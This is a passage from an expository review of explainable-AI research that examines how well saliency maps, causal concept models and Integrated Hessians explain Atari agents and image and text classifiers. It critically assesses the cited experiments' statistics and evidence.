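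The result is evidence against the agent having a concept of a tunnel that applies anywhere on the screen. It doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels where it usually makes them, and the experiment measured salience rather than where the agent sent the ball. The inference also depends on a network with such a concept showing equal salience wherever the tunnel is. That is plausible when the whole scene is mirrored but less so when only the bricks move, because a tunnel far from the ball may matter less to the agent's next action.

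### A false score

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player on the saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the agent had learned to use the score as a guide to the board, and so followed similar paths in each game.

They changed the score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps, replaced it at similar intervals with a random number from 1 to 200, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. For each version they averaged 50 runs of 1,000 time steps. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the salience of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game.

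Atrey and colleagues then correlated the change in reward with the change in salience. If salience reflected how the score influenced the agent's actions, the two should have changed together.

| Change to the score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero at intervals | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number at intervals | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
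| Frozen | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counted down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but in its table three of the four have p-values below 0.001. With 1,000 time steps, even a weak correlation will pass that test, especially as neighbouring steps are not independent. These correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for about 7.5% of the variance. Part of that may come from how the experimenters handled deaths, since after a death they held the reward at its last value and set the salience to zero, which changes both at once.

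This experiment partly supports the maps. Only the score had changed, so the reward could fall only if the agent acted differently. The agent therefore does depend on those pixels, as the maps indicated. But nobody could have worked out from the maps how the agent was using the score, because the score was equally salient when the agent played well and when it died early.

### Enemies near and far

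When Atrey and colleagues watched the agent play Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. This suggests that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers first checked their impression on 1,000 frames of unmodified play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away.

They report no correlation between distance and salience in ordinary play, but again their tables don't quite match this. In the object maps, one of the five enemies has a correlation of −0.275, with a tiny p-value. Another has −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 is inconsistent with that figure, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. In the perturbation maps, all five enemies have correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient, as the observers had thought.

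The link mostly disappeared under intervention. In the object maps, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant. The gradient maps did not change in response to the moves. In the perturbation maps, only one enemy kept a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.126). The other four enemies had fewer measurements, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

These figures support intervention better than the paper's own summary does. In the perturbation maps, distance and salience varied together during ordinary play, and only moving the enemies showed that distance was not the main cause. Something else, perhaps the enemy's place on the board, may have affected both. If distance and salience had never varied together, observing ordinary play would have been enough to reject the hypothesis. Nobody measured whether the agent avoids enemies, so that remains open.

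### What the experiments refute

Read literally, a perturbation map shows only how much the network's output changes when particular pixels are altered. None of the three experiments contradicts that, and the false score supports it. Atrey and colleagues refuted three inferences that people had drawn or might draw from such maps: that the network has a general concept of tunnels, that salience relates to play in a particular way, and that enemies are salient because of their distance. Randomisation tests do not test such inferences.

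The paper goes further and concludes that saliency maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour. This is a fair warning against relying on maps alone, but three cases are too few to estimate how often such inferences fail, and the authors chose them for being atypical, interesting or popular. Nobody has tested the remaining claims in their survey, so the share that would fail is unknown.

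The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one training algorithm with one network design in two games. The method needs a simulator that lets the experimenter edit the state, and Atrey and colleagues add that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with a memory, which carry information over from earlier frames. Still, the interventions revealed facts about the network that the maps did not show, such as its dependence on the tunnel's position, and the maps had helped the experimenters choose what to test.

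### Beyond two games

Later work on Pong found a similar mistake in interpreting saliency maps. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes maps for agents trained with two common algorithms, PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a human player would expect. Suspicion arose because a different kind of agent, with readable decision rules, based its moves on the height of the opponent's paddle. The ball flickers on the screen, but the opponent follows it, so the opponent's paddle shows roughly where the ball is. When the experimenters made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, performance dropped. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but it was a mistake to infer from the three highlighted objects that the agent used them as a person would.

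Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this work with a collection of more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Their HackAtari software edits the memory of the original games while they run, so it does not need a rewritten simulator. To separate the opponent's movement from the ball's in Pong, it reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the software overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value, so the opponent stands still. This ought to make no difference to a player who watches the ball.

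They tested agents from several algorithms on about 30 variations of 17 games. Most variations made the game easier or changed only its looks, but every type of agent did worse overall, which removes the objection that the original finding depended on one network design. In a separate study, 128 people who had practised the original games adapted far better. But the agent tests measured game scores rather than salience, and a lower score doesn't by itself reveal which feature an agent relied on. An agent that has never seen a parked car in Freeway may fail just because the picture is new. The Pong variation is more informative because it changes one suspected cue and keeps the rest the same.

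Blüml and colleagues hold that only altering the environment can expose such shortcuts explicitly. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, had instead looked for an automatic measure. They object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection both to form their hypotheses and to check them. The objection is fair for the Breakout test but less so for Amidar, where the checks were numerical. Huber and colleagues used insertion tests instead, on 1,000 frames from each of four games.

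The scores depended on what covered the frame at the start. In Pac-Man, maps made by moving a black square scored 3.08 when black covered the hidden pixels, against 0.53 for random maps. When random noise covered them, the same maps scored 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with a grey square scored 2.98 with noise, but with black they scored about the same as random maps. An automatic measure removes the observer's judgement from the check, but here it mostly gave high scores to maps made with a covering similar to the one used in the test. The measure also tests whether pixels matter, which was not the question in the tunnel experiment.

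Huber and colleagues suggest that saliency maps may mark the displayed score because a high score predicts reward. A DQN agent's estimate of the future reward of each action combines how well the game is going with how much the choice of action matters. Most methods regularly marked the score, but SARFA, which isolates what is specific to the chosen action, did not mark it in any map they looked at. In Amidar, the score's link to reward can't be the whole explanation, because changing the score changed what the agent did.

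### From single maps to attention profiles

Explanations of what would have to change for an agent to act differently are still under-represented, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), is the most direct attempt to answer the criticism of saliency maps. They say their approach turns saliency from a mainly exploratory tool into "a more systematic instrument". They add up the saliency scores of all pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball, and average the totals over 50 fixed frames. The resulting profile shows how saliency, which they call "attention", divides among the labelled objects. They repeat this during training to get a trajectory. The profile leaves out the background, which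 in their own version of Pong received more than 60% of the saliency from every method they tried except layer-wise relevance propagation, the one they mainly use.

Beylier and colleagues concede that a profile alone can't establish whether the agent uses a feature, and they back their profiles with experiments of varying strength, the best of which is in Breakout. Late in training, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score and the wall, chosen so that a similar number of pixels changed, and found no measurable effect on any of the agents. The profiles had correctly predicted which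 agents would be affected by recolouring the bricks.

A follow-up varied the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. Larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and the DQN agents that attended more to the bricks coped worse with new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

Other evidence in the paper is closer to correlation. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents mostly went for the ball that received more attention. But the reward scheme could have produced both the attention and the choice, since an agent that earns points for hitting the second ball will learn to hit it whatever the map looks like. According to the main text, swapping the balls' colours did not change these choices, but the appendix it cites reports the attention of newly trained agents, not their choices.

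In a third task, a simulated arm presses coloured buttons. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent relied on its sense of joint position because the buttons never moved. They trained new agents with moving buttons and found more attention on the buttons (p = 0.009). But these agents had barely learned the task, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons. The comparison shows what agents learn in a different environment, and is only indirect evidence of what the first agents relied on. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agent and see whether it missed them.

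The claim to be systematic is therefore strongest for the simple inference that an agent depends on how a highly salient object looks. None of the experiments moves an object in a trained agent's game and measures its salience again, as Atrey and colleagues did. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may obscure relations such as distance, and the inferences that failed in Breakout and Amidar were mostly about location, distance and use.

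Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, still regard the validation of saliency maps as an open problem. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through it, and its memory and screen match an established emulator exactly on 64 games. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the ordinary gradient of the picture with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and has no slope. A smoothed version puts the entire response on the cannon. Because we know how the console works, we can tell which of the two maps is right. Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked saliency methods this way or examined a trained agent. The console can be used to trace why each pixel is on the screen, but testing whether an agent has learned what a tunnel is would still require moving the tunnel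 in the game.

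## Causal models built over a network's concepts and internal units

Saliency maps are criticised for not being causal. Besides editing a game's memory, researchers can respond by building a causal model of the network itself, with its concepts or internal units as the variables. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a bird classifier. The classifier's "has red plumage" concept is active for every picture of a cardinal, but its prediction depends on "has crest". An explanation that cites red plumage looks right but would mislead anyone who relied on it.

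### What "causal" can mean for a network

Scientists who study a disease or an economy don't know the mechanism, and their experiments are costly. Someone with a trained network has every weight, can set any number inside it to any value, and can run it again in a moment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a small network as its example:

$$X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} H_1 \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} H_2 \xrightarrow{\;f_3\;} Y$$

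The input $X$ determines the values $H_1$ in the first hidden layer, which determine the values $H_2$ in the second, which determine the output $Y$. The functions that compute $H_1$, $H_2$ and $Y$ form a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes. Intervening means overwriting one of the equations. A researcher can set a unit to zero, replace the computation of several units with a simpler one, or "patch" in the value a unit had on another input. The input and the intervention fully determine the result.

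*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) starts from the fact that a network's inputs cause its output. Changing one input value doesn't change the others, even if the true features they represent are related. This gives a causal argument for computing Shapley values by replacing absent features with values drawn independently of the features that are present.

Gradients can also be used in causal analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching an activation. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so it takes much less compute than trying every patch, but the results are approximate.

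Researchers must still choose which variables to change, what values to give them, and what to hold fixed. The choice of what to hold fixed can by itself determine the result. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a bird has red plumage or a crest, and 0 otherwise. For a bird with both, removing the crest changes nothing, so the crest has an effect of 0. Adding a crest to a bird with neither raises the output from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1. The Shapley value averages the two and gives ½. All three numbers are causal, and a reader needs to know which one an explanation reports.

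### Averaging the effect of an input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, made an early attempt to derive attributions from causal principles. They define the average causal effect of setting input $x_i$ to the value $\alpha$ as

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)\,] - \text{baseline}_i$$

Here $do(x_i = \alpha)$ is an intervention that sets the input $x_i$ to $\alpha$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the other inputs. The baseline is the average of the first term as $\alpha$ varies evenly over the feature's range. In their account, gradient and perturbation methods measure an individual causal effect, which is the effect of one change to one particular input.

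Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that a feature's attribution score depends on the values of the other features, which they call misleading. For $f = ab$ with a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients gives $a = 3$ a score of about 3.5 when $b$ is 5 and about 51 when $b$ is 100. But raising $a$ by one adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second, so someone who asks about a particular input may want the scores to reflect that difference.

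Averaging can also hide a feature completely. Suppose a model outputs $x_1 x_2$, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is zero whatever value either input is set to, so both features have an average causal effect of zero, although they alone determine the output. *Null importance* (2026) avoids this problem by defining a feature as causally irrelevant only if the whole distribution of outcomes stays the same for every value the feature could be set to. Setting $x_1$ to 0 makes every product 0, while setting it to 1 lets the product vary from −1 to 1, so $x_1$ is relevant.

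The most telling test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. They built the data so that the first three items determined the class. Integrated gradients gave the third item a score of 0.2, and their method gave it zero. They then replaced each item with noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the first item changed 1,956 predictions, noise in the second changed 9, and noise in the third changed none. The score of zero was therefore correct for this network, which had never learned to use the third item even though it helped determine the class.

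The same figures agree less well with the rest of the map. It gives the second item a score of 0.72 and the first only 0.48, although noise in the first changed over 200 times as many predictions. The map is for one sequence and the noise was mild, so the two needn't match exactly. Still, the noise experiment is the reason to believe the zero, and anyone can run it without computing an average causal effect. To compute that effect, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the network with a second-order approximation around the average input and fit a polynomial to the results. For ordinary feedforward networks, they also assume that the inputs don't cause one another.

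### Concepts from autoencoders

A causal model of single neurons would be accurate but of little use to most readers. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) point out in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that a network's weights already are such a model. Knowing that a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian does not help someone who wants to know whether the network needed to see a head. The researchers therefore built a causal model with variables larger than single neurons.

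Harradon and colleagues found these variables with autoencoders, networks that compress data into a code and then rebuild the data from it. They inserted several at different depths of an image classifier. Each code consists of feature images, one of which might be bright wherever there is a head. They trained each autoencoder to rebuild the activations at its depth, leave the classifier's final probabilities unchanged, and keep its code sparse and smooth. They gave preserving the probabilities far more weight than rebuilding the activations, so an autoencoder could distort the activations as long as the classification stayed the same. They adjusted the balance between the aims until the output "seemed reasonable".

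The autoencoders may also make interventions more realistic. Activations in a layer vary together in complicated ways, so overwriting a few of them directly may produce a combination that no photograph could cause, much as covering part of an image with a grey square can produce an unnatural input. Harradon and colleagues expect the decoder to turn an edited code into plausible activations, but they report no test of this.

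They then ran the classifier on many images and blanked each feature image at random with a probability of 0.1. They reduced every feature image to its average brightness, sorted the averages into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of arrows with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Each concept depends only on the concepts one level earlier. The effect of setting concept $x_i$ on an outcome $x_j$ is

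$$\mathrm{Effect}(x_i \to x_j) = P(x_j \mid do(x_i), Z) - P(x_j \mid Z)$$

where $Z$ is whatever is known about variables that $x_i$ doesn't influence. As an invented example, suppose the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.9 when the outline concept is high and 0.5 when it is low, and the earlier layers make a high value 70% likely. Without intervention the probability is 0.78 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Setting the outline high raises it to 0.9, an effect of 0.12. To get one figure per concept, Harradon and colleagues average the effects over the values the concept might have, weighted by how probable each is given all the evidence.

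In a pedestrian detector, a concept that seems to mark a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097 across the dataset, compared with 0.0007 for one that seems to mark feet. Harradon and colleagues conclude that the detector may not depend much on seeing the feet. The paper does not show or name the concept with the largest effect, 0.175.

Many approximations separate the detector from the statement about feet. The autoencoder stands in for the real activations, and blanking is the only intervention. Averaging the brightness discards where in the picture a feature appears, and using only two bins discards most of the information about its strength. The Bayesian network assumes that these coarse values are enough to predict the next level. A person decides that a feature image means "feet" by comparing it with the most similar examples in the dataset. Any of these steps could have made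 the feet look unimportant.

Harradon and colleagues say that a good concept model would give the same relation between inputs and outputs as the neuron-level model and respond in the same way when someone changes the input, but they give no figures for how closely theirs does so. It is also unclear what the Bayesian network adds to the experiments it summarises. A researcher can blank the "feet" image and measure the change in the detector's output directly, without bins or probability tables. Covering the feet in real photographs would also test whether the "feet" label is right.

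### When nobody can set the concept

Some concepts are hard to change. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler give the example of a skin lesion's symmetry. Making a symmetric lesion asymmetric requires repainting much of the picture, which also changes the lesion's area, colour and border length. This can be done in infinitely many ways, which may give different results. Every such change is what Atrey and colleagues, in their work on Atari games, called a fat-hand intervention.

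Reimers and colleagues therefore test for causation without intervening. If a feature and a prediction vary together, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The prediction comes after the feature, so it can't be the cause. They argue that the only possible common cause is the true class, since melanomas tend both to look a certain way and to be classified as melanoma. So they hold the true class constant and check whether the feature and the prediction still vary together.

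They tried this on a network that distinguishes pictures of boxes from pictures of crosses and can use only one small pattern of pixels. Seven patterns separate the classes perfectly, and each explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the network's output. Within a class, only the pattern stored in the network's single filter still varied with the output. On real skin images, they found that a classifier used symmetry to recognise seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not to recognise melanoma.

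The method works only if there is no other common cause. If asymmetric melanomas also tend to have longer borders, and the classifier uses only the border, symmetry will vary with the prediction within the class and the test will wrongly flag it. This could hardly happen in the toy example, where the pixels had independent noise, but the features of skin lesions may not be independent.

### Cutting connections inside the network

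Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, work with the network's own units and intervene on the connections between them. For a unit $j$, they multiply its outgoing weights $w_j$ by a factor, usually zero, and measure the treatment effect

$$\mathrm{TE}_j = \hat{y}_{w_j = 0}(X) - \hat{y}_{w_j}(X)$$

Here $X$ is a set of images from one class, $\hat{y}$ is the network's score for them, and all other weights stay fixed. A t-test, which compares an average with its spread, determines whether the effect differs from zero at the 5% level. A unit is critical if cutting its connections significantly lowers the score for the class, and harmful if cutting them raises it.

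Testing every connection would take too long, so the method works backwards from the output. It first finds the critical units in the last hidden layer. One layer earlier, it cuts only the connections that lead to those units, and it continues this way towards the input. The result is a graph of critical units for each class. To produce a saliency map for one image, the method averages the signals that arrive along the graph's connections. The map is therefore derived from the causal model, which reverses the usual order of layering.

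This method makes fewer approximations than the Bayesian network, since the real network produces every measured effect, but they matter. Cutting one unit at a time misses pairs in which either unit can replace the other, like the crest and the red plumage in the classifier that needs only one of them. Averaging over a class misses a unit that helps with half of the images and hurts with the other half. At a 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 units with no average effect will pass by chance, and the main text mentions no correction for this. The backward search also misses a unit that acts only through units it has already rejected.

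Ahmad and colleagues tested the graphs by masking critical units in four networks that classify everyday photographs. Masking fewer than a fifth of the critical units made accuracy on the class drop drastically, and masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of a network's units on average. This is good evidence that the units matter together and not just one by one. But the main text doesn't compare these results with masking the same number of random units, and it reports accuracy only for that class. Masking units that every class depends on would produce the same drop, so the experiment doesn't show that the graph is specific to its class.

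They also repeated the search 1,000 times with weaker cuts, down to about half strength, and between 98% and 100% of the units appeared every time. So the graph hardly depends on the strength of the cuts. But all the runs share the other choices, so their agreement can't reveal errors those choices introduce.

The saliency maps made from the graphs changed less than those of any competing method when the experimenters added slight noise to the image. Some of this stability is expected because the graph is fixed for each class, and a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. To measure faithfulness, Ahmad and colleagues used a deletion test that replaces image regions with their average colour. Their maps did better than most others on two small datasets but were only comparable to the rest on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For large networks, then, the heatmaps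 had no clear advantage in faithfulness over those from methods without a causal graph. The graph does give experts something to inspect and test inside the network, and Ahmad and colleagues say they designed it for experts, not to produce concepts that other people could interpret.

### Mediation analysis over named concepts

Rountree and colleagues start from concepts that people have already named and labelled, so nobody has to guess what a unit stands for. They borrow mediation analysis from economics and epidemiology, which divides an effect according to the routes it takes. A drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in some other way. Blood pressure is then a mediator, the part of the effect that runs through it is indirect, and the rest is direct. With several mediators, the total effect is

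$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE} + \sum_j \mathrm{IE}_j + \mathrm{IE}_\mu$$

where DE is the direct effect, $\mathrm{IE}_j$ is the indirect effect through mediator $j$, and $\mathrm{IE}_\mu$ collects the interactions that belong to no single mediator.

In CCW-Net, Rountree and colleagues freeze a trained network up to its last internal layer and add a new encoder and output head, which they call a wrapper. The encoder turns that layer's output into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents how present the concept is, and its direction represents how the concept appears in this case. The output head computes the answer from these vectors alone, so nothing can bypass the concepts and the direct effect is zero by design.

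In the formulas that follow, $h$ is the new head, $M$ the full set of concept vectors, $M_j$ the vector for concept $j$, and $\hat{Y} = h(M)$ the wrapper's output. A zero in bold means that all concept vectors are zero. The criteria use three kinds of change:

$$\Delta^0 = \hat{Y} - h(\mathbf{0}), \qquad \Delta^0_j = h(\mathbf{0}_{j \leftarrow M_j}) - h(\mathbf{0}), \qquad \Delta^{\mathrm{cf}}_j = h(M_{j \leftarrow \tilde{M}_j}) - \hat{Y}$$

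The first switches on all the concept vectors together, starting from zero. The second switches on only concept $j$. The third leaves the other concepts as they are and replaces concept $j$ with $\tilde{M}_j$, a vector that a separate generative model draws as if the concept's label were the opposite. Training then penalises departures from three conditions:

- **Necessity:** $\Delta^{\mathrm{cf}}_j = 0$ for every concept that is absent.
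- **Sufficiency:** $h(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \Delta^0_j = Y$, where $Y$ is the expert's output. The present concepts, each added separately, should reproduce the right answer.
- **Independence:** $\Delta^0 = \sum_j \Delta^0_j$. The separate contributions should add up to the joint one.

An optional fourth term stops one present concept from doing all the work.

The necessity condition switches on an absent concept and penalises any change in the output. This differs from the usual meaning of "necessity", where removing something changes the output, and it fits badly with the other two conditions. Suppose that "Climb" adds 0.4 to an aircraft's pitch command whenever it is present. If contributions add up, switching "Climb" on during a dive should also add 0.4, but the necessity condition requires zero. All three conditions can hold only if the "Climb" vector drawn for a dive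 points in a different direction from those seen in real climbs. This may be why the conditions helped mainly when concepts were vectors. With 16 numbers per concept, they raised the share of the effect that runs through present concepts by 8.1 percentage points in a flying task and 11.8 in a driving task. With one number per concept, the changes were −0.9 and 2.4 points.

### Reading the results

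To measure that share, Rountree and colleagues compare similar test inputs that differ in one concept. In the flying task, one aircraft follows another, steering ahead of it ("Lead") or behind it ("Lag") while climbing or diving. They might compare "Lead" with "Lag" while the aircraft climbs in both cases. They then swap the concept vectors one at a time, record how much each swap changes the output, and average over all orders, as for a Shapley value.

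The reported share for a concept uses only comparisons in which that concept's label stays the same. When "Lead" becomes "Lag", for example, the measure compares "Climb", which is present, with "Dive", which is absent, and leaves out "Lead" and "Lag". A high share therefore means that absent concepts have little effect on the output, not that the present ones account for that percentage of the decision. In the driving task, exactly one of "Straight", "Left" and "Right" is present at a time, so the present concept's label changes in every comparison, and the estimator assigns it the joint effect of the pair that changed.

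| Task and model | Share through present concepts | Error in copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, CCW-Net | 94.5% ± 2.2 | 0.125 |
| Flying, CCW-Net without the causal conditions | 88.1% ± 4.3 | 0.124 |
| Flying, CW-Net | 50.0% ± 6.2 | 0.122 |
| Driving, CCW-Net | 89.8% ± 2.5 | 0.0419 |
| Driving, CCW-Net without the causal conditions | 87.5% ± 4.9 | 0.0419 |
| Driving, CW-Net | 33.1% ± 1.6 | 0.0015 |
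| Birds, CCW-Net without the causal conditions | 91.3% ± 0.3 | not applicable |
| Birds, concept bottleneck model | 41.6% ± 0.6 | not applicable |

CW-Net is an earlier wrapper that uses one number per concept, and a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then uses them to predict the answer. The margins are 95% intervals over ten training runs. CW-Net predicted the concepts with at least 90% accuracy in both control tasks, but its shares are what one would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all concepts, present or not. So a concept label can be right even when the output hardly depends on it. This is the paper's most useful finding, and it applies to any system that displays concepts next to its decisions.

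The evidence for training with mediation analysis is weaker. Most of the gain over CW-Net comes from the new head, in which an absent concept has a vector near zero and so adds almost nothing. The causal conditions add 6.4 points in the flying task and 2.3 in the driving task, where the intervals overlap widely. Adding these conditions to CW-Net's design raised its share in the flying task only from 50.0% to 51.7%. The bird models were trained without the conditions. For birds, the experimenters also used a simpler measure, which sets each concept to absent in turn. CCW-Net's high share there is partly a result of its design, because its absent concepts are already close to zero.

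The causal conditions had their best result in a version of the flying task with a placebo concept, an extra concept that should have carried no effect. The placebo received 98.2% of the effect without the conditions and 28.2% with them. That is a large improvement, but a user would still see more than a quarter of the effect assigned to the placebo. The method also depends on clean labels. When the experimenters corrupted 10% of the labels in the flying task, the share fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in a larger version of the model, while accuracy at predicting the concepts barely changed.

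### From the wrapper back to the original

Each of these effects holds, as Rountree and colleagues say, "within the wrapper architecture's SCM" (structural causal model). The original network uses its own head, which the wrapper discards, to compute its answer from the last internal layer.

Both models share the same frozen part. If the encoder can predict "has crest" from it, the original's last layer contains information about crests, but the original head may not use it. Two heads can give the same answers for different reasons. If all the red birds in a dataset have crests, the original may rely on colour and the wrapper on the crest, and no test image will distinguish them. To tell them apart, one would have to alter the images, for instance by recolouring the plumage, and check whether both models respond alike. Rountree and colleagues report no such comparison.

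In the driving task, the wrapper doesn't even copy the original's behaviour closely. Its squared error is about 28 times that of CW-Net and corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.2 on controls that run from 0 or −1 to 1. Judged by eye, both wrappers could complete the track, but that is a looser standard than matching the original's actions. A CCW-Net with 16 numbers per concept copied the actions much better, with an error of 0.0031, but the share through present concepts fell to 71.9%. The bird wrapper was trained on the true species rather than the original classifier's answers, so it is better described as a new classifier built on the old one's features.

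Using CCW-Net to explain the original network assumes, without verification, that the list of concepts covers what matters, that the labels are right, and that the new head relies on the same things as the old one. The generative model and the matched comparisons add further approximations. Harradon and colleagues also substitute another model for the network, but theirs at least summarises interventions on the network with its original layers still in place.

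The gap disappears if the wrapper replaces the original. Rountree and colleagues aimed to train an interpretable policy, and if that policy flies the aircraft, the measured effects belong to the model in use. They argue for building in the causal structure during training because ordinary training does nothing to make a network's output depend on the concepts it displays. CW-Net illustrates this, and so does iVAE, a method that learns to keep separate factors apart. In the flying task, iVAE achieved a perfect score for separating the factors, yet only 47.6% of the effect ran through the present concepts. An audit after training can reveal such a failure but can't repair it, whereas a training objective can discourage it. Rountree and colleagues evaluated the control tasks with an estimator that shares none of the training penalties, so that the model wouldn't score well merely for meeting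 its own training objective.

This argument is sensible for someone about to build a system who can accept some loss of accuracy. It is less useful to a hospital or regulator that must explain a decision an existing network has already made. The wrapper can at most suggest that the crest mattered, and to check, they would still have to edit the crest out of the picture and run the original network on the result.

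## Attributing an attribution to other inputs

A saliency map scores each feature but doesn't explain the score. Suppose a classifier judges the film review "this movie was not bad" to be positive. A map can mark "bad" as important, but a single score for "bad" can't show that "not" reversed its effect. Some methods therefore apply attribution a second time, to measure how much feature $j$ contributed to the score of feature $i$. These methods don't need labelled concepts or a new output head.

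### Integrated gradients applied to themselves

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that a feature's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input. If someone replaces "not" with "very", the score of "bad" changes too. This function has derivatives, so integrated gradients can explain it in the same way as they explain the network's output. The result is called Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different features $i$ and $j$, the second-order score is

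$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x'$ is again the baseline, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the two applications of the method. The second derivative measures how much the effect of one feature changes as the other changes. It is zero if the model adds up a separate function of each feature. When $i$ and $j$ are the same feature, the formula has an extra term with the first derivative.

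A five-word sentence produces a table of 25 numbers. The row for "bad" adds up to the ordinary score of "bad", and the whole table adds up to the difference between the outputs for the sentence and for the baseline. Janizek and colleagues interpret each diagonal entry as a feature's main effect, which is its score minus its interactions with other features. The table is symmetric, so "not" contributes as much to the score of "bad" as "bad" does to the score of "not". Butler and colleagues describe the same construction in general terms and add that applying the method a third time gives scores for triples of inputs.

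A hallway lamp with a switch at each end illustrates the benefit. Flipping either switch alone turns the lamp on, but flipping both leaves it off. Janizek and colleagues explained a network that computes this function, with both switches down as the baseline. The integrated-gradients scores were identical whether both switches were down or both were up, so a reader couldn't tell whether the switches did nothing or cancelled each other out. Integrated Hessians gave a negative interaction when both were up. Each switch alone raises the output by 1 and the two together raise it by 0, so the interaction is −2.

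### Simulated data, film reviews and leukaemia drugs

Networks built from ReLUs need an adjustment first. Their output is made of flat pieces joined at sharp bends, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bends, and the formula would find no interactions. In the preprint of *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve:

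$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the integral. It sets how closely the curve follows a ReLU, with smaller values making the curve smoother. Janizek and colleagues prove that, for a network with one layer, the number of sample points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with $\beta^2$. More smoothing therefore reduces the computation needed, but it also makes the function being explained differ more from the base model. They rely on a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that replacing the ReLU with this curve hardly changes the outputs or the first-order scores.

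They tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data whose label was a known sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten features. A network learned the data almost perfectly. They then removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and recorded how fast its error rose. Retraining tests the data rather than the original network, but that matters little when the network has learned the data this well. According to the main text, Integrated Hessians beat all the existing methods on all five kinds of interaction, but the graph's caption makes an exception for an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, a game-theoretic score for pairs. That estimate was far slower and would have taken about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Integrated Hessians also passed the tests that randomise the model and the labels.

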